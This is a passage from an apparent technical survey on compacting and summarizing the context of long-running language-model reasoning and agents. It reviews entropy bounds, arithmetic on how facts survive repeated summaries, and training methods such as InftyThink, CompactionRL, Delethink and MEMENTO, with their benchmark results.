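They also acknowledge two limits. The approach assumes that reasoning divides into fairly independent stages that the model can condense, so it may help little where the stages depend heavily on each other. A plain-text summary also has no explicit way to mark how important or how firmly established each item is. In the next segment, the model has to infer this from the wording, and it could mistake a guess for a proven result.

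### When agents can forget their reasoning

An agent's reasoning leads to actions, and their results often contain the same information. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, studied when this makes the reasoning expendable. Let *B* be one paragraph of reasoning, *C* the context before the reasoning began, *B*₍earlier₎ the paragraphs before *B*, and *K* everything else the agent keeps, including *C*, the other paragraphs, its action and the result. For any later outcome *Y*, they prove that

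*I*(*B*; *Y* | *K*) ≤ *H*(*B* | *C*, *B*₍earlier₎)

The right-hand side is the paragraph's entropy, a measure of how hard it was to predict from the text before it. If a reader could have predicted the paragraph almost word for word, deleting it removes almost no information.

Their method uses this to choose which paragraphs of reasoning to delete. After each step, a second model estimates how uncertain each token in the newest reasoning was and averages the result over each paragraph. The harness replaces the lowest-scoring 80% of paragraphs with a placeholder but keeps all actions and results. The theorem supports this rule only loosely, because it concerns a paragraph's total entropy rather than its average per token. A long paragraph with 150 bits in total can score below a short one with 40 bits and be deleted first.

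On 260 tasks in programming, office work, security and web use, the method cut input tokens by 25.5% and raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.718. All of the gain came from the 60 security tasks, where the score rose from 0.478 to 0.707. Scores fell in the other three areas, from an average of 0.765 to 0.721 across 200 tasks. In a separate comparison on 80 tasks, deleting all earlier reasoning raised the score from 0.627 to 0.718, and even deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens raised it to 0.680. These results suggest that much old reasoning is unnecessary, but they don't show that the method reliably picks the right parts to remove.

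Smaller experiments tested where the necessary information was. In one office task, the agent scored 0.872 whether it had all its reasoning or only the latest. The score fell to 0.760 when Wang and colleagues deleted the latest reasoning, and to 0.675 when they deleted all of it. After the agent had written the relevant code to disk, clearing its reasoning left the score at 0.759. However, the agent then wrote about 2.5 times as much new reasoning, so it seems to have reconstructed some of what it lost.

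In another test, the agent had already seen an error message. It went straight to editing the code in all nine runs when the message was still in the context. When the message was hidden, it ran another command in all nine and got the same error again. It could recover the information because it could still run the faulty program.

Wang and colleagues also examined 265 points at which the method removed reasoning. When a plan or conclusion existed only in the removed reasoning, the agent later replanned, rederived something or reasoned further in 67.3% of cases, compared with 36.2% otherwise. Within the same tasks, the difference was 19.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 37.1), so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

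Except in the test with the hidden error message, these experiments removed only reasoning. That reasoning was expendable because the records of actions and results remained, but compaction can remove those records too. An agent that writes its conclusions to a file before compaction is less likely to lose them than one that relies on the old conversation.

### Writing the summary before the need is clear

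Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the later steps, but the model writes the summary before taking them. At that point it has the original question but not the smaller questions that will arise while answering it.

Suppose a 10-million-token chain includes 200,000 independent yes-or-no test results, one for every 50 tokens, and a later step will need one of them. The summary needs only one bit if the model knows which result that will be, but it has to cover all 200,000 if any of them might be needed. To recover each result with probability *p*, it then needs at least 1 − *h*(*p*) bits per result, where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). With 85,000 bits for 200,000 results, *p* can't exceed about 0.86, even with the best possible encoding. Recording 85,000 results exactly and guessing the rest would give about 0.71, and readable prose would do much worse.

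Document compression has the same difficulty. *Thinking as Compression* (2026) notes that methods that shorten a document without using the question can miss details that matter only for a particular question. Its method trains a model to read the question and the document and write a short trace, from which a second model answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 55.6 with the full documents, 70.1 with traces a quarter of the length, and 70.0 with traces an eighth of the length. LLMLingua-2, which shortens text without using the question, scored 41.1 and 29.9 at those lengths.

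Access to the question explains only part of this gap. The trace-writing model was also trained on examples from the same datasets, and it could do much of the reasoning before the second model received any input. Still, its result shows that heavy compression need not reduce accuracy when the model compressing the text is given the question first.

A model at a boundary may have some indication of what it will need. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of a separate model that read the agent's context. Given two points, one that the agent would follow with rederivation or further planning and one that it would not, the classifier scored the first higher about 84% of the time. This could help a harness choose when to compact, but it would not identify which details to keep.

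### How small losses compound

If a fact survives each boundary with probability *p*, it survives *k* boundaries with probability *p*ᵏ. The table applies this to the chains from the earlier examples.

| Chain | Boundaries | Survival at *p* = 0.98 | Survival at *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens, million-token window | 10 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 10 million tokens, 200,000-token window | 51 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
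| 10 million tokens, compacting at 20,000 | 666 | About 1 in 700,000 | 0.51 |
| A year of reasoning, 200,000-token window | 16,000 | Practically 0 | About 1 in 9 million |

Losing 2% of facts at each boundary would be hard to notice at any single boundary, but it removes most of the early facts by the end of the 51-boundary chain. For a fact to have an even chance of surviving the year, the loss per boundary would have to be about 1 in 23,000. Many conclusions also depend on several facts. If a proof needs 20 facts from the first segment and each survives independently with probability 0.95, the probability that all 20 survive is 0.36.

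These figures assume that *p* stays the same at every boundary, including for facts that have already survived many. In practice, some facts are more likely to survive than others. Suppose half of them, such as the main goal, always survive, and the other half survive each boundary with probability 0.96. The average survival rate at the first boundary is still 0.98, but 56% of the facts survive all 51 boundaries instead of 36%. For a given average at the first boundary, such differences always raise the share that survives to the end, because the fragile facts disappear early and the durable ones remain.

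A fixed summary length, however, limits how many old facts can survive. If a full summary holds 200 facts and each segment adds four that must be included, four old ones have to be dropped, so old facts survive at an average rate of 0.98 however well the model writes. A rate of 0.999 would allow only one new fact every five segments. The rate also depends on segment length. Condensing 20,000 tokens into 5,000 should lose less than condensing 200,000 into 5,000, so using the same *p* for the row with 666 boundaries is probably too pessimistic.

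Losses can also occur together, since a poor summary that drops a whole topic may lose all 20 facts in the proof at once. If each fact has a 0.95 chance of surviving, the chance of keeping all 20 is 0.36 when losses are independent, but 0.95 when the facts survive or disappear as a group. Keeping related facts together is therefore better for a proof that needs all of them, though one poor summary can then lose the whole set.

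The result changes more if the model can recover lost facts. Suppose it loses an available fact at 2% of boundaries, and in each later segment has a 10% chance of recovering a missing one by rereading or recomputing it. The chance that the fact is available then levels off at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or about 83%, instead of falling toward zero. Recovery requires repeated work, and the model can't recover an observation whose source no longer exists.

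Wang and colleagues prove a related bound on behavior. If deleting reasoning changes the probabilities of the agent's next action by at most *ε*ₜ at step *t*, in total variation distance, then the distributions of whole runs differ by at most

1 − (1 − *ε*₁)(1 − *ε*₂)…(1 − *ε*ₖ)

With a change of 2% at each of 51 steps, this comes to 0.64, and the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to that much. The bound doesn't require the changes to be independent, but the limit at each step has to hold for every history that both versions of the agent could reach. The actual change in score may be smaller, since two runs can take different routes to the same answer.

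## Experiments that train a model to continue from its own summary

Training can change the survival rates in the previous section by changing what a model writes down at a boundary and how well it resumes from it. The Sudoku models learned from exact summaries, which ordinary mathematics and software work lack. For such work, researchers instead train the model to imitate another model's summaries, or have it write its own and reward it when the work succeeds.

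### Imitating another model's summaries

InftyThink starts from OpenR1-Math, a public collection of 220,000 long reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for mathematics problems. A program cuts each trace at sentence or paragraph breaks into segments of at most 4,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model, then summarizes every segment except the last. Each segment becomes one training example. The model being trained learns to write the segment and its summary from the question and the previous summary. For the last segment, it learns to write the answer instead of a summary.

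This turned 220,000 traces into 333,000 examples, or about 1.5 segments per trace. More than half of the traces fit into a single segment, so the models trained on many examples without any summary and few with a long series of summaries.

Yan and colleagues trained two versions of each of seven models, one on the original traces and one on the segmented ones, so both versions learned from the same problems and reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of four of these models in percent, first with ordinary reasoning and then with InftyThink. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions. The average also includes 30 harder problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

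| Model | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average over all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.5 → 91.3 | 43.9 → 53.0 | 74.8 → 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.1 → 82.3 | 41.4 → 47.5 | 68.5 → 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.9 → 93.1 | 57.4 → 59.4 | 82.1 → 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.2 → 95.8 | 63.5 → 68.2 | 85.7 → 86.9 |

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 32.9% to 44.0%. Small models gained most, and the two largest did slightly worse on MATH500. Part of the gain may come from a weakness in the comparison models. Many base models are pretrained on sequences of only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so they handle long uninterrupted reasoning poorly. When Yan and colleagues used a standard method to extend the comparison models' context window, it made up only some of the difference. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a much longer window, also gained 2.3 points on average, so short windows can't explain the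 whole gain.

A run could have at most ten segments, and therefore nine boundaries, but typical runs had fewer. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote about 20,000 tokens per AIME problem, or roughly five segments, and about 6,800 tokens per MATH500 problem.

Yan and colleagues also ran the loop without training a model for it. They interrupted an ordinary reasoning model every 4,000 tokens, had a second model summarize the work so far, and prompted the first to continue from the summary. With Llama 3.3 70B as the summarizer, the score on GPQA Diamond was 31.9%, against 34.7% for uninterrupted reasoning and 35.5% after InftyThink training. When the reasoning model summarized its own work, the score fell to 26.8%. But on AIME 2024, both untrained versions scored about two points higher than uninterrupted reasoning. The comparison with InftyThink doesn't isolate the quality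 of the summaries, because the untrained loop always cuts at a fixed length, while an InftyThink model controls when it stops.

Another problem is that Llama wrote each training summary with all earlier segments in view, while the trained model sees only its last summary and the current segment. Suppose the first segment finds that a sequence repeats every 14 terms. Llama leaves this out of the first summary but includes it in the second, because it can still see the first segment. The model is then trained to write "14" with nothing in its context to support it. Many such examples could teach a model to add plausible but unsupported details to its summaries.

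### Rewarding the whole run

InftyThink+ removes this mismatch by having a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, write each training summary from only the previous summary and the current segment, which is all the trained model will have. Segments contain up to 6,000 tokens and summaries up to 1,000. Yan and colleagues also changed the source data and the summarizing model, so comparing the two papers' scores can't show how much this correction helped.

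The larger change is reinforcement learning. After an initial stage of imitation, the model attempts each problem several times, in up to five segments per attempt, and a program checks the final answer. A correct run receives a reward *R* of 1 and an incorrect one 0. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each run with the other attempts at the same problem:

*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*

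Here *μ* is the mean reward of the attempts and *σ* is their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is about 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for the successful attempts and −0.58 for the failed ones. Training then makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, including all of its summaries, and every token of a failed attempt less likely.

In one variant, Yan and colleagues multiply the reward by 1 − ((*n* − 1)/5)² for a run of *n* segments. The reward for a correct answer is then 1 after one segment, 0.84 after three and 0.36 after five. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with averages that also cover MATH500 and AIME 2025.

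| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Average accuracy | Average tokens | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning, imitation only | 26.7% | 29.4% | 41.7% | 12,100 | 111 |
| Ordinary reasoning, with reinforcement | 38.8% | 29.8% | 47.3% | 14,450 | 149 |
| Summaries, imitation only | 29.5% | 32.3% | 44.1% | 14,240 | 78 |
| Summaries, with reinforcement | 50.9% | 37.5% | 54.0% | 20,020 | 100 |
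| Summaries, with reinforcement and a reward for brevity | 44.0% | 35.5% | 50.6% | 10,660 | 48 |

The summarizing model wrote 39% more tokens than the ordinary one after reinforcement learning, so some of its lead could come from reasoning longer. But the variant with the brevity reward wrote a quarter fewer tokens than the ordinary model and still scored 3.3 points higher. With a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the lead was much smaller. Summarizing averaged 58.7%, against 57.1% for ordinary reasoning and 56.7% for the brevity variant. The main benefit there was speed, since summarizing halved the time per problem.

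Yan and colleagues then changed one part of the loop at a time. When they forced the 1.5-billion-parameter model to summarize after 5,000 tokens instead of letting it choose when, its AIME 2024 score fell from 50.9% to 48.4%. Before reinforcement learning, the same change had lowered the score by only one point.

They also replaced the model's summaries with ones by Qwen3-4B-Instruct. This raised the score from 29.5% to 32.4% before reinforcement learning but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.4% afterwards. Scores on two other tests changed in the same directions. The model had evidently learned to write summaries that suited the way it continued from them. An ordinary reasoning model given its summaries continued less well and gained almost nothing from those after the second. Resuming from a summary therefore seems to be a separate skill from writing one.

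### One reward for many summaries

A run with four summaries still gets only one reward. If the model writes an excellent first summary but later makes an arithmetic slip, training discourages both. Training also encourages the model to leave an important result out of a summary if it happens to derive that result again later.

Such errors cancel out over many runs, but slowly. Suppose a weak first summary lowers the chance of success from 50% to 45%. The expected difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 800 runs with the weak summary and 800 with a good one. Each further boundary adds other causes of success and failure, which makes the effect of any one summary harder to detect. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, call the final reward a noisy guide to individual compactions because the effect of an early summary passes through many later actions and possibly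 through later summaries.

One remedy is to rerun part of the same attempt with and without a summary. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) base their training method, *ReSum*, on this comparison. (A 2025 method with the same name replaces a web-search agent's history with a summary.) The model writes several complete solutions to a problem. Where a solution contains a phrase such as "in summary", the software removes the phrase and has the model rewrite the rest. Elsewhere, it inserts such phrases at random points and has the model continue from there. Training then compares the rewards of the solutions with and without summaries.

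With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ReSum averaged 41.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 37.6% for GRPO and 39.8% for DGPO, a method that gives more weight to difficult problems. ReSum's solutions were also 18.6% shorter than DGPO's. Most of the benefit came from testing the summaries that the model had begun on its own. The average fell to 38.9% without those tests and to 40.7% without the inserted phrases. The reward also includes a bonus of up to 0.2 for summarizing, even when the answer is wrong, so an increase in summarizing after training is not by itself evidence that the summaries help.

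These runs crossed no boundaries, so the model could still attend to all its earlier reasoning, and its outputs had at most 4,096 tokens. The experiment supports branching as a way to assign credit, but it doesn't test whether a model can continue from a summary alone. Branching would also take a lot of compute in long runs. In a chain of 10 million tokens with 51 boundaries, one new branch from each boundary to the end would add about 250 million tokens.

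### Scoring a summary by what follows it

A summary can also receive its own score soon after the model writes it. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, note that models reason more reliably in short contexts than in long ones, so they use a model's behavior in a short context as the standard for its behavior after a summary. A fixed model, the solver, does the reasoning, and a second model, the summarizer, learns to write the summaries.

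For each training question, the solver reasons for 4,096 tokens and then writes eight alternative continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. The summarizer condenses all but the last 128 tokens of the reasoning into at most 512. Cao and Xie then calculate how probable the solver finds each token *y*ᵢ of a continuation in two contexts. One contains the full reasoning, and the other contains only the summary and the last 128 tokens. The difference is

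Δᵢ = log *P*(*y*ᵢ | summary) − log *P*(*y*ᵢ | full reasoning)

The solver also conditions both probabilities on the question and the earlier tokens of the continuation. If the solver gives the next token a probability of 0.8 after the full reasoning but 0.2 after the summary, Δᵢ is −1.39. Δᵢ is 0 when the two probabilities are equal.

A plain average of these differences favored summaries that copied the latest reasoning, because most tokens depend mainly on the text just before them. Cao and Xie correct for this with a weight *w*ᵢ, which measures how much worse the solver predicts a token from a copy of the recent text than from the full reasoning. The weight is zero for a token that the recent text already predicts equally well. The score for one continuation is

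Σ *w*ᵢ min(Δᵢ, 0) / Σ *w*ᵢ

and the summary's score is the average over the continuations, with a penalty if the summary reaches its length limit. The calculation needs no correct answers, and later mistakes by the solver can't affect it. Its weakness is its short horizon. If a detail matters only 50,000 tokens later, leaving it out usually has no effect on a score that covers the next 1,024.

The effect is clear in an artificial task where the solver had to work out 64 unrelated multiplications in order. Every 2,048 tokens, the software replaced the solver's context with the question and a state of at most 256 tokens.

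| Context | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Uninterrupted reasoning | 46.9% |
| Untrained summarizer | 72.9% |
| Copy of the last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| Trained summarizer | 82.2% |
| Progress note written by a fixed rule | 87.5% |

No multiplication depends on another, so the low score for uninterrupted reasoning reflects the growing context, not the difficulty of the later problems. Most of the improvement came from emptying the context, and an untrained summary was no better than a plain copy. Some untrained summaries described the current multiplication as the whole task, so the solver finished it and stopped. After training, 90.0% of the summaries stated which problems the solver had completed, up from 51.8%. Runs with the trained summarizer crossed 5.8 boundaries on average.

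Cao and Xie then ran tests on 220 competition problems and three kinds of puzzle, with about 32,000 tokens of reasoning in total per run. In mathematics, a solver with 4 billion parameters scored 40.4% without interruption, 45.0% with an untrained summarizer and 46.5% with a trained one. Training mattered more in Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between cells, where the scores in the same order were 45.2%, 34.2% and 46.1%. Untrained summaries lowered the score by 11 points, and trained ones raised it to slightly above the uninterrupted level. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the scores were 37.5%, 34.0% and 41.6%.

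A program compared summaries of the same reasoning before and after training. In Futoshiki, the share of items from the reasoning that appeared in the summary rose from 33% to 57%. In mathematics it rose only from 22% to 27%, but the share of summary items that were missing from the reasoning or contradicted it fell from 29.5% to 6.8%. The training score doesn't check facts directly, but an invented value can make the solver's next steps less like those it would have taken with the full reasoning. A summarizer trained only to stay below the length limit scored 48.1% on AIME problems, compared with 59.3% for one trained with the full signal, so brevity doesn't explain the improvement.

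### Comparing an agent with its uncompacted self

Jiang and colleagues use a similar standard for agents, but they train a single model that both acts and writes the summaries. After a compaction, the agent continues from the shortened context. For each token it writes, they calculate how far the model's probabilities differ from those it would have given with the context from immediately before the compaction. They sum these differences over the segment to get the behavior distortion, *D*.

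This provides two training signals in addition to the final reward. The summary receives a reward of −*D*, so a summary that changes the agent's behavior less scores better. Each token of the later actions receives

log *P*(token | full context) − log *P*(token | compacted context)

which is positive when the full context would have made that token more likely. The agent thereby learns to act from a summary as it would have acted from the full history. Both signals come from runs that the training already produces, so they require no extra attempts.

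The comparison covers one segment at a time. At a second compaction, the agent's context already begins with the first summary, so measuring the change against that context can't detect what the first summary left out, and only the final reward can penalize the omission.

Jiang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B with a 32,000-token window and up to three compactions. They used BrowseComp-Plus, which contains research questions that the agent answers by searching documents, and SWE-bench Verified, which contains real faults in software projects. All agents with compaction used the same compaction settings, and all reinforcement learning used the same tasks.

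| Training | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000, with compaction | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Final reward only | 32,000, with compaction | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Final reward and summary signal | 32,000, with compaction | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Final reward and action signal | 32,000, with compaction | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| All three | 32,000, with compaction | 62.8% | 51.1% |
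| Final reward only | 128,000, no compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% |

The summary signal alone made the agent slightly worse at research questions, and its summaries there grew from 1,146 to 1,788 tokens. Clearer credit for summaries is apparently not enough unless the agent also learns to act on them. The full method scored 4.6 points higher than final-reward training on research questions and 4.3 points higher on software faults. The software result is more reliable because it comes from 500 tasks rather than 150, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point across evaluation runs, compared with 3.9 for research questions. The agent with the large window still scored 4.4 points higher on software faults, so training closed only about half of the gap.

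### A test on larger programming agents

In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained larger agents with the final reward alone. Their main model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion parameters and used a window of 80,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the agent summarizes its history, keeps its last two actions and their results word for word, and continues. It can do this up to three times per task. They tested the agents on 200 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified and all of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

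| Training of GLM-4.5-Air | Compaction during the test | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement | No | 57.8% | 18.0% |
| No reinforcement | Yes | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement without compaction | Yes | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| Reinforcement with compaction, no training on the summaries | Yes | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | Yes | 66.4% | 26.2% |

CompactionRL scored 6.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 points higher on Terminal-Bench than the same model with untrained compaction. That starting model was stronger than the public GLM-4.5-Air because Li and colleagues had first trained it on runs by the newer GLM-4.7. Reinforcement learning without compaction accounts for 2.7 of the 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. Training on the summaries accounts for 1.9 points there and 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. The smaller gains are uncertain, since standard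 deviations across three evaluations were as high as 2.8 points. The pattern was similar for GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with 30 billion parameters, where training on the summaries added 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on Terminal-Bench.

Unlike InftyThink+, the method assigns credit using a second model, called a critic, which estimates from the context at each token how likely the run is to succeed. Two summaries in the same run can therefore receive different credit. Li and colleagues also reduce the credit for early segments, because the calculation would otherwise treat the final reward as if it arrived at the end of every segment. They multiply a segment's credit by *λᴺ*, where *λ* is slightly below 1 and *N* is the number of tokens the agent writes after that segment. With *λ* = 0.9999 and 10,000 later tokens, the factor is about 0.37.

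Without this reduction, GLM-4.5-Air scored 63.0% and 22.5%. SUPO, an earlier method that gives every segment of a run the same credit, reached 61.8% and 21.3%, barely more than untrained compaction. This is the most direct evidence that how training divides credit affects the result, although the two methods differ in other details too.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved 55.5% of the SWE-bench tasks with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5% with its own, and 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Runs averaged only about one compaction each, so one better summary can raise the solve rate by several percentage points.

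The researchers also trained GLM-4.5-Air without compaction in a window of 160,000 tokens. It scored 64.0% and 22.1%, lower than CompactionRL on both tests. However, the compacting agent could fill its 80,000-token window up to four times, for a total of up to 320,000 tokens. The result shows that compaction can compete with a window twice as large, but it doesn't show that a summary is as good as the original text.

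### Going beyond the training length

Most of these runs continued from a summary very few times. The limits below come from the maximum number of segments or the token budget, and many runs ended before reaching them.

| Work | Most boundaries in a run |
|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, InftyThink | 9 |
| Yan and colleagues, InftyThink+ | 4 in reinforcement learning |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 |
| Cao and Xie, mathematics and puzzles | About 8 at 32,000 tokens and 32 at 128,000 |
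| Jiang and colleagues | 3 in the main test, 7 with a smaller window |
| Li and colleagues, CompactionRL | 3 |

Two of the studies tested models with more context-window boundaries than were used in training. Jiang and colleagues reduced the window from 32,000 tokens to 16,000 but kept the total at 128,000, which allows seven compactions instead of three. Their agent still answered 60 to 63% of the research questions, and it outperformed agents trained on the final reward alone by an especially large margin at this setting.

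Cao and Xie trained their summarizer on only one boundary at a time, but the solver's accuracy continued to rise up to 128,000 tokens. On AIME problems it reached 63.3%, 10.3 points above uninterrupted reasoning. Across all the mathematics problems, however, the 4-billion-parameter solver did equally well at 128,000 tokens with an untrained summarizer. Cao and Xie suggest that the extra tokens let the solver reconstruct what poorer summaries had omitted. The trained summarizer still led by 9.4 points on Futoshiki and 6.6 on Sokoban.

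These long runs avoided a major source of loss, because the summarizer never had to condense an old summary. In the two puzzles, the state accumulated every summary. In mathematics, it kept the first summary and the seven most recent ones, so after 32 boundaries it had dropped 24 summaries and kept the other eight in their original wording. A chain that rewrites one summary 32 times could behave quite differently.

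An error can also pass from one segment to the next. Cao and Xie compared their method with Reasoning Cache, in which the solver makes complete attempts of up to 16,000 tokens and writes a note for the next attempt. At 128,000 tokens, Reasoning Cache did 4.2 points better in mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter solver but 6.1 points worse in Futoshiki. A mistaken conclusion that a Futoshiki puzzle had no solution could enter the note, and later attempts repeated it.

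With so few boundaries, a good summarizer and one that would fail in a long chain can get nearly the same score. At the survival rates of 0.98 and 0.999 from the earlier examples, 94% and 99.7% of the facts remain after three boundaries. Task scores could easily differ by less than they vary between evaluation runs, even though the same two rates lead to very different results after 51 boundaries.

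## Experiments that carry over original text or internal states

Three other methods rely less on rewritten summaries because they carry over some of the original text or the model's internal states. Delethink keeps the last stretch of the model's reasoning word for word. CliffCompaction keeps short excerpts from an agent's record. Memento still writes summaries, but it also keeps the internal states the model computed while writing them, when the original reasoning was still in its context.

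### Restarting from the last few thousand tokens

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, introduced Delethink, which needs no summary. The model reads the question and reasons for up to *C* tokens. If it hasn't finished, the software empties the context and restarts the model from the question and the last *m* tokens it wrote. The model then adds up to *C* − *m* new tokens before the next restart. Over *I* segments, the reasoning can therefore reach a length of

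*C* + (*I* − 1)(*C* − *m*)

With *C* = 8,000 and *m* = 4,000, this is 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens for five segments and 96,000 for 23. The software also attaches the first 100 tokens of the first segment to the question, because they may contain a plan.

In this setting, the model writes 4,000 new tokens in each segment after the first, and exactly those tokens carry over to the next segment. Each token therefore stays in view for only 4,000 to 8,000 later tokens. If the model finds early that a sequence repeats every 14 terms, it must restate this in every segment until it needs it. Nothing prompts the model to do this, so it has to learn the habit through reinforcement learning.

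As with InftyThink, computation grows linearly with the length of the reasoning because the context has a fixed maximum length. Filling a context of 8,000 tokens takes about 32 million attention comparisons, including those for rereading the carried text. Each further 4,000 tokens of reasoning requires another 32 million.

| Length of reasoning | Comparisons in one growing context | Comparisons with Delethink |
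|---|---|---|
| 24,000 tokens | 288 million | 160 million |
| 96,000 tokens | 4.6 billion | 736 million |
| 1 million tokens | 500 billion | 8 billion |

The saving in total computation is smaller, because the rest of the network processes most tokens twice, once when the model writes them and once after the restart. Aghajohari and colleagues calculate that, for their model, Delethink needs as much computation as uninterrupted reasoning at about 30,000 tokens and one-seventeenth as much at a million. Its memory use also stays constant, whereas the KV cache for a million tokens of uninterrupted reasoning by their 1.5-billion-parameter model would fill the memory of an H100, a data-center chip from Nvidia.

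Researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. One version reasoned with Delethink's restarts and the other without interruption, both for up to 24,000 tokens. The Delethink version did better on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another American mathematics competition, and matched or slightly beat the other version on science questions and programming. A third version, trained to reason without interruption for only 8,000 tokens, scored 5.5% lower than the Delethink version, so the reasoning after the first restart was useful.

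The two 24,000-token versions differed more when they could exceed their training length. Ordinary reasoning stopped improving at about 24,000 tokens, while Delethink kept improving up to 128,000. It needed as many as 140,000 tokens, or about 33 boundaries, to solve some AIME 2025 problems.

Aghajohari and colleagues then trained the Delethink model for another 150 steps with a limit of 96,000 tokens. It reached 49% on AIME 2024, with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens and crossing about seven boundaries. From timing single training steps at chosen lengths, they estimate that training at an average length of about 96,000 tokens would take 7 H100-months with Delethink and 27 without it, where an H100-month is one chip running for a month. The model's solutions in this run averaged less than half that length, so the saving was smaller.

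### How much text the model has to carry

Models can also use the Delethink loop without being trained for it. Aghajohari and colleagues compared it with uninterrupted reasoning of up to 32,000 tokens on AIME 2024. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 37.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 54.4% to 64.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 68.9% to 71.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

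Some of this gain probably comes from reasoning for longer. A model whose context never holds more than 8,000 tokens of its own work may act as if it had plenty of room left and delay its answer. When the researchers ran their ordinary 24,000-token model in the Delethink loop, its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by almost 4%, and the gain was smaller with 16,000-token contexts. But extra length doesn't help by itself. When they deleted the smallest model's conclusions and appended "Wait" to make it continue in the same context, its score on AIME 2024 fell to 24.6%. In one example, it reached the correct answer three times and then abandoned it.

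Larger models needed more context. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two open reasoning models, came close to their usual accuracy with contexts of 16,000 tokens but fell short of it with 8,000. Both were tested on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, where a question counted as solved if most attempts agreed on the right answer. GPT-OSS solved 161 with Delethink and 159 without it, and Qwen3 solved 138 either way.

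Aghajohari and colleagues also varied *m* from 1,000 to 7,000 tokens while keeping *C* at 8,000 and the total at about 44,000. The accuracy of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models barely changed, which suggests that 1,000 tokens can be enough for competition mathematics. But a smaller *m* also means fewer restarts, at most 5 when a run carries 1,000 tokens and 36 when it carries 7,000. Qwen3-30B-A3B benefited from a larger state on AIME and programming problems. With contexts of only 2,000 tokens, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models almost never finished within the budget.

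Crosswords put more strain on memory because every answer constrains the ones that cross it. Aghajohari and colleagues chose them as a task on which Delethink might fail. On 7 × 7 grids, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 did about as well with Delethink as without it. On 14 × 14 grids, they did worse with Delethink but still solved some puzzles.

A finished 14 × 14 grid has at most 196 letters, which would fit easily into a few thousand tokens. The working material takes up more space, since it includes candidate words, rejected words and the reasons for rejecting them. The models also weren't trained for the loop, so they hadn't been taught to copy out the grid before a cut. The result shows that verbatim text from the end of a segment is a poor substitute for an organized record when a task has many details to track, but it doesn't show how well a trained model would do. Aghajohari and colleagues say the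 method could never work for tasks that depend on the whole context, such as finding a passage in a long document.

### Keeping the internal states of a summary

Delethink clears the KV cache at each boundary and computes new internal states for the text it carries over. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) keep part of the old cache. They trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, called a memento, after each one. The model can attend to the whole block while it writes the summary. The software then deletes the block's states from the cache but keeps the summary's states. The model continues in the same run and can attend to the question, all earlier summaries and the current block.

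Training required reasoning with sensible divisions, and strong models failed when Kontonis and colleagues asked them to divide a whole trace at once. The researchers therefore had a model rate each gap between sentences from 0, the middle of a thought, to 3, a major change of direction. A program then chose the cuts that maximized

Σ *s* / *K* − 0.5 *σ* / *μ*

Here *s* is the rating of each cut, *K* is the number of blocks, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the block lengths. The second term penalizes a division into one huge block and several tiny ones.

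A GPT-5 model wrote the summaries. Another call to the model graded each one out of ten and named specific omissions, such as a missing formula. On the first attempt, 28% of summaries scored at least eight, and after two rounds of criticism 92% did. The collection covers 228,000 traces. Blocks averaged 1,150 tokens, and their summaries averaged 194.

The model that wrote these summaries received every block of the trace at once, so its input showed which details later steps would use. The trained model lacks this information when it writes its own summaries.

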